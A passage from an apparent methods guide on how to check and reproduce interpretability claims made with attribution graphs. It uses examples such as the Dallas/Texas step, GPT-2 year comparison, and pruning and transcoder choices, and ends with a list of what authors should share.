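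The 14 failures matter more for the Dallas claim. Features that mean "Texas" or promote "Austin" should be inactive when the prompt is about Oakland, and those in the paper's chart were. However, this evidence is only correlational, because the paper includes no interventions. The paper also lists the Dallas prompt as "The capital of Texas is", which needs no intermediate step, but its charts include features for "Dallas" and "containing". A reader needs the exact prompts to repeat the comparison.

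Different features can also represent the same idea in different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger sets of transcoders had even more specialised features. A reader who tests whether the same six Texas features appear in a prompt about Houston could therefore reject a sound claim, because other features may represent Texas there. Comparing groups of features avoids this problem but brings back the uncertainty about labels.

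### Replications by other groups

Researchers first found the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so finding it in Gemma-2-2B replicates the result in a different model. In a multi-organisation report from August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that several groups had reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings, though with some missing pieces and some features nobody could interpret. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, researchers found features that track where a clause ends. Changing these features altered how the model continued the ambiguous fragment "Because the suspect changed the file".

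Hanna and colleagues also repeated an experiment on language. Gemma-2-2B normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value throughout the text, the model continued in English. This supports the earlier finding that a model can represent basketball separately from the language of its answer.

The replications are not fully independent. Lindsey and Ameisen co-wrote the original paper, the circuit-tracer paper and the August report, and a distortion in the method would affect all three. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the company Goodfire wrote their own code, which at least guards against programming errors.

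Goodfire's study is especially useful because its results can be compared with earlier findings. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained transcoders on the same model, made a graph for the 1711 prompt, and measured which years each important feature promoted for every possible starting year.

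Some features resembled the earlier neurons, but the features as a whole followed a less regular pattern. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in year 90. Another affected the answer only when the war began in year 11. A third promoted small numbers, which is usually wrong for this task, and a fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones.

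Labels based on passages alone would have hidden much of this. The first feature seemed to pick out the later of several dates in the passages that activated it, so an analyst would reasonably have labeled it "greater than". Goodfire could not explain why the feature's measured effect was different, but suggested that the measurement treats each feature in isolation and may not suit transcoders.

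It is also unclear which account is more accurate. Goodfire's researchers chose features from one prompt and picked the clearest or most interesting examples by hand, whereas the 2023 study combined many prompts. Goodfire's researchers think combining prompts might remove some irrelevant features. They also ran no interventions, so their study doesn't show which of the odd features the model needs.

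### One prompt, more than one graph

Even for a single prompt, the graph depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as the pruning threshold. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the same acronym graph at four thresholds. A threshold of 0.95 kept 236 nodes, the default of 0.8 kept 55, and 0.7 kept 27. Their completeness score, roughly the share of influence on the nodes that the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then to 0.58. The Dallas link uses a threshold of 0.6. A reader can't infer the Dallas graph's completeness score from another model's graph, but could easily check whether the Texas group still looks as important at 0.8.

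The type of transcoder can change the apparent mechanism. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues made one graph with cross-layer transcoders and another with a separate transcoder for each layer. The per-layer graph had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph couldn't show. If the model works that way, the simpler cross-layer graph is misleading.

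Other methods can give a different account of the same mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues mention research in which models appear to represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show lookup-table features, such as the one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Both accounts may describe the same calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" a smooth structure into separate pieces.

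In 2026, Patel and colleagues rebuilt the graphs for their 100 capital-city prompts from the model's own neurons, without transcoders. They call this a first step towards a systematic comparison. They used the method in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which groups neurons by their connections. A Texas step that appears in both kinds of graph is less likely to be a product of the transcoders.

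As a further test, researchers could train the same type of transcoder twice from different random starting values, called seeds. The two transcoders would number their features differently and might also divide up the model's activity differently, so features could not be matched by number. Researchers could instead check whether blind labellers find a Texas group in both sets of features, and whether suppressing it has a similar effect. A mechanism that appeared with only one seed would be hard to attribute to the model.

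### Parts of the calculation that stay hidden

Some prompts are unsuitable for these graphs because the important step happens in the model's attention. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs in many such cases as "essentially useless". For example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text after the letter B, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

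Newer methods, such as the attention nodes described in the previous section, also trace attention. A reader of an older graph should ask whether the claimed step could depend on where the model attends. The Dallas graph, for example, treats attention as fixed, so it doesn't show why the model carried information about Texas to the end of the sentence.

Error nodes can hide a mechanism completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal. The graphs also show only active features by default. If a model answers a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features, the graph leaves out those features even though they are the most important ones.

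Readers also rarely learn how many graphs the author looked at. Patel and colleagues are unusually open about this. They made graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model choose 10 for review, and found two of the 10 interesting. The abstract of *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* on ICML's website gives 200 snippets instead of 1,000, possibly because it describes an earlier version.

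One of the two graphs is for the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning to name a river. That may be right, but a pattern found by searching 1,000 graphs could be a coincidence (the multiple comparisons problem), so the claim needs to be tested on new prompts about highways and rivers, and with an intervention.

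Outsiders can do only some of the checks on a closed model. Anyone can open the published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku and relabel their features from the passages provided. Anyone with access to the model could also test it on other sums. But outsiders can't regenerate the graph or suppress the "_6" features. They have to trust the developer on those two checks, which matter most, or look for the same mechanism in an open model, which may work differently.

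### What an author should share

The following list is an inference from the five checks and their limits, not a published standard. For a claim about an open model, the author should share:

- the graph file before pruning, along with the pruning settings and the share of influence that comes from error nodes
- the exact prompt and its tokens, the model version, the transcoder files, and the address and version of the code
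- a dated copy of the passages and promoted tokens for every pinned feature, so that the evidence survives changes to an online dictionary
- a second link to the same graph with no labels, groups or pinned nodes, for readers who want to make their own
- a sentence on why each group belongs together, with a note of doubtful members and any groupings the author tried and dropped
- for each intervention, the features, word positions, layers, strengths and starting values, whether attention was fixed, and the full list of probabilities before and after
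- interventions that failed, and the results of equally strong changes to unrelated features
- every prompt the author tried, how they chose the ones they show, and the prompts where the mechanism did not appear

Recording the whole list might take an extra day for a graph like the Dallas one, and much less if the software recorded the steps as the author worked. An author with only an hour should start with the transcoders, the intervention settings and the prompts that didn't work, because a reader can't recover these from the finished graph.

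The developer of a closed model can share everything except the model and its transcoders. It could partly make up for withholding them by letting outside researchers choose some features and prompts, running the interventions, and publishing all the results. The researchers should write down the effects they expect before they see any results.
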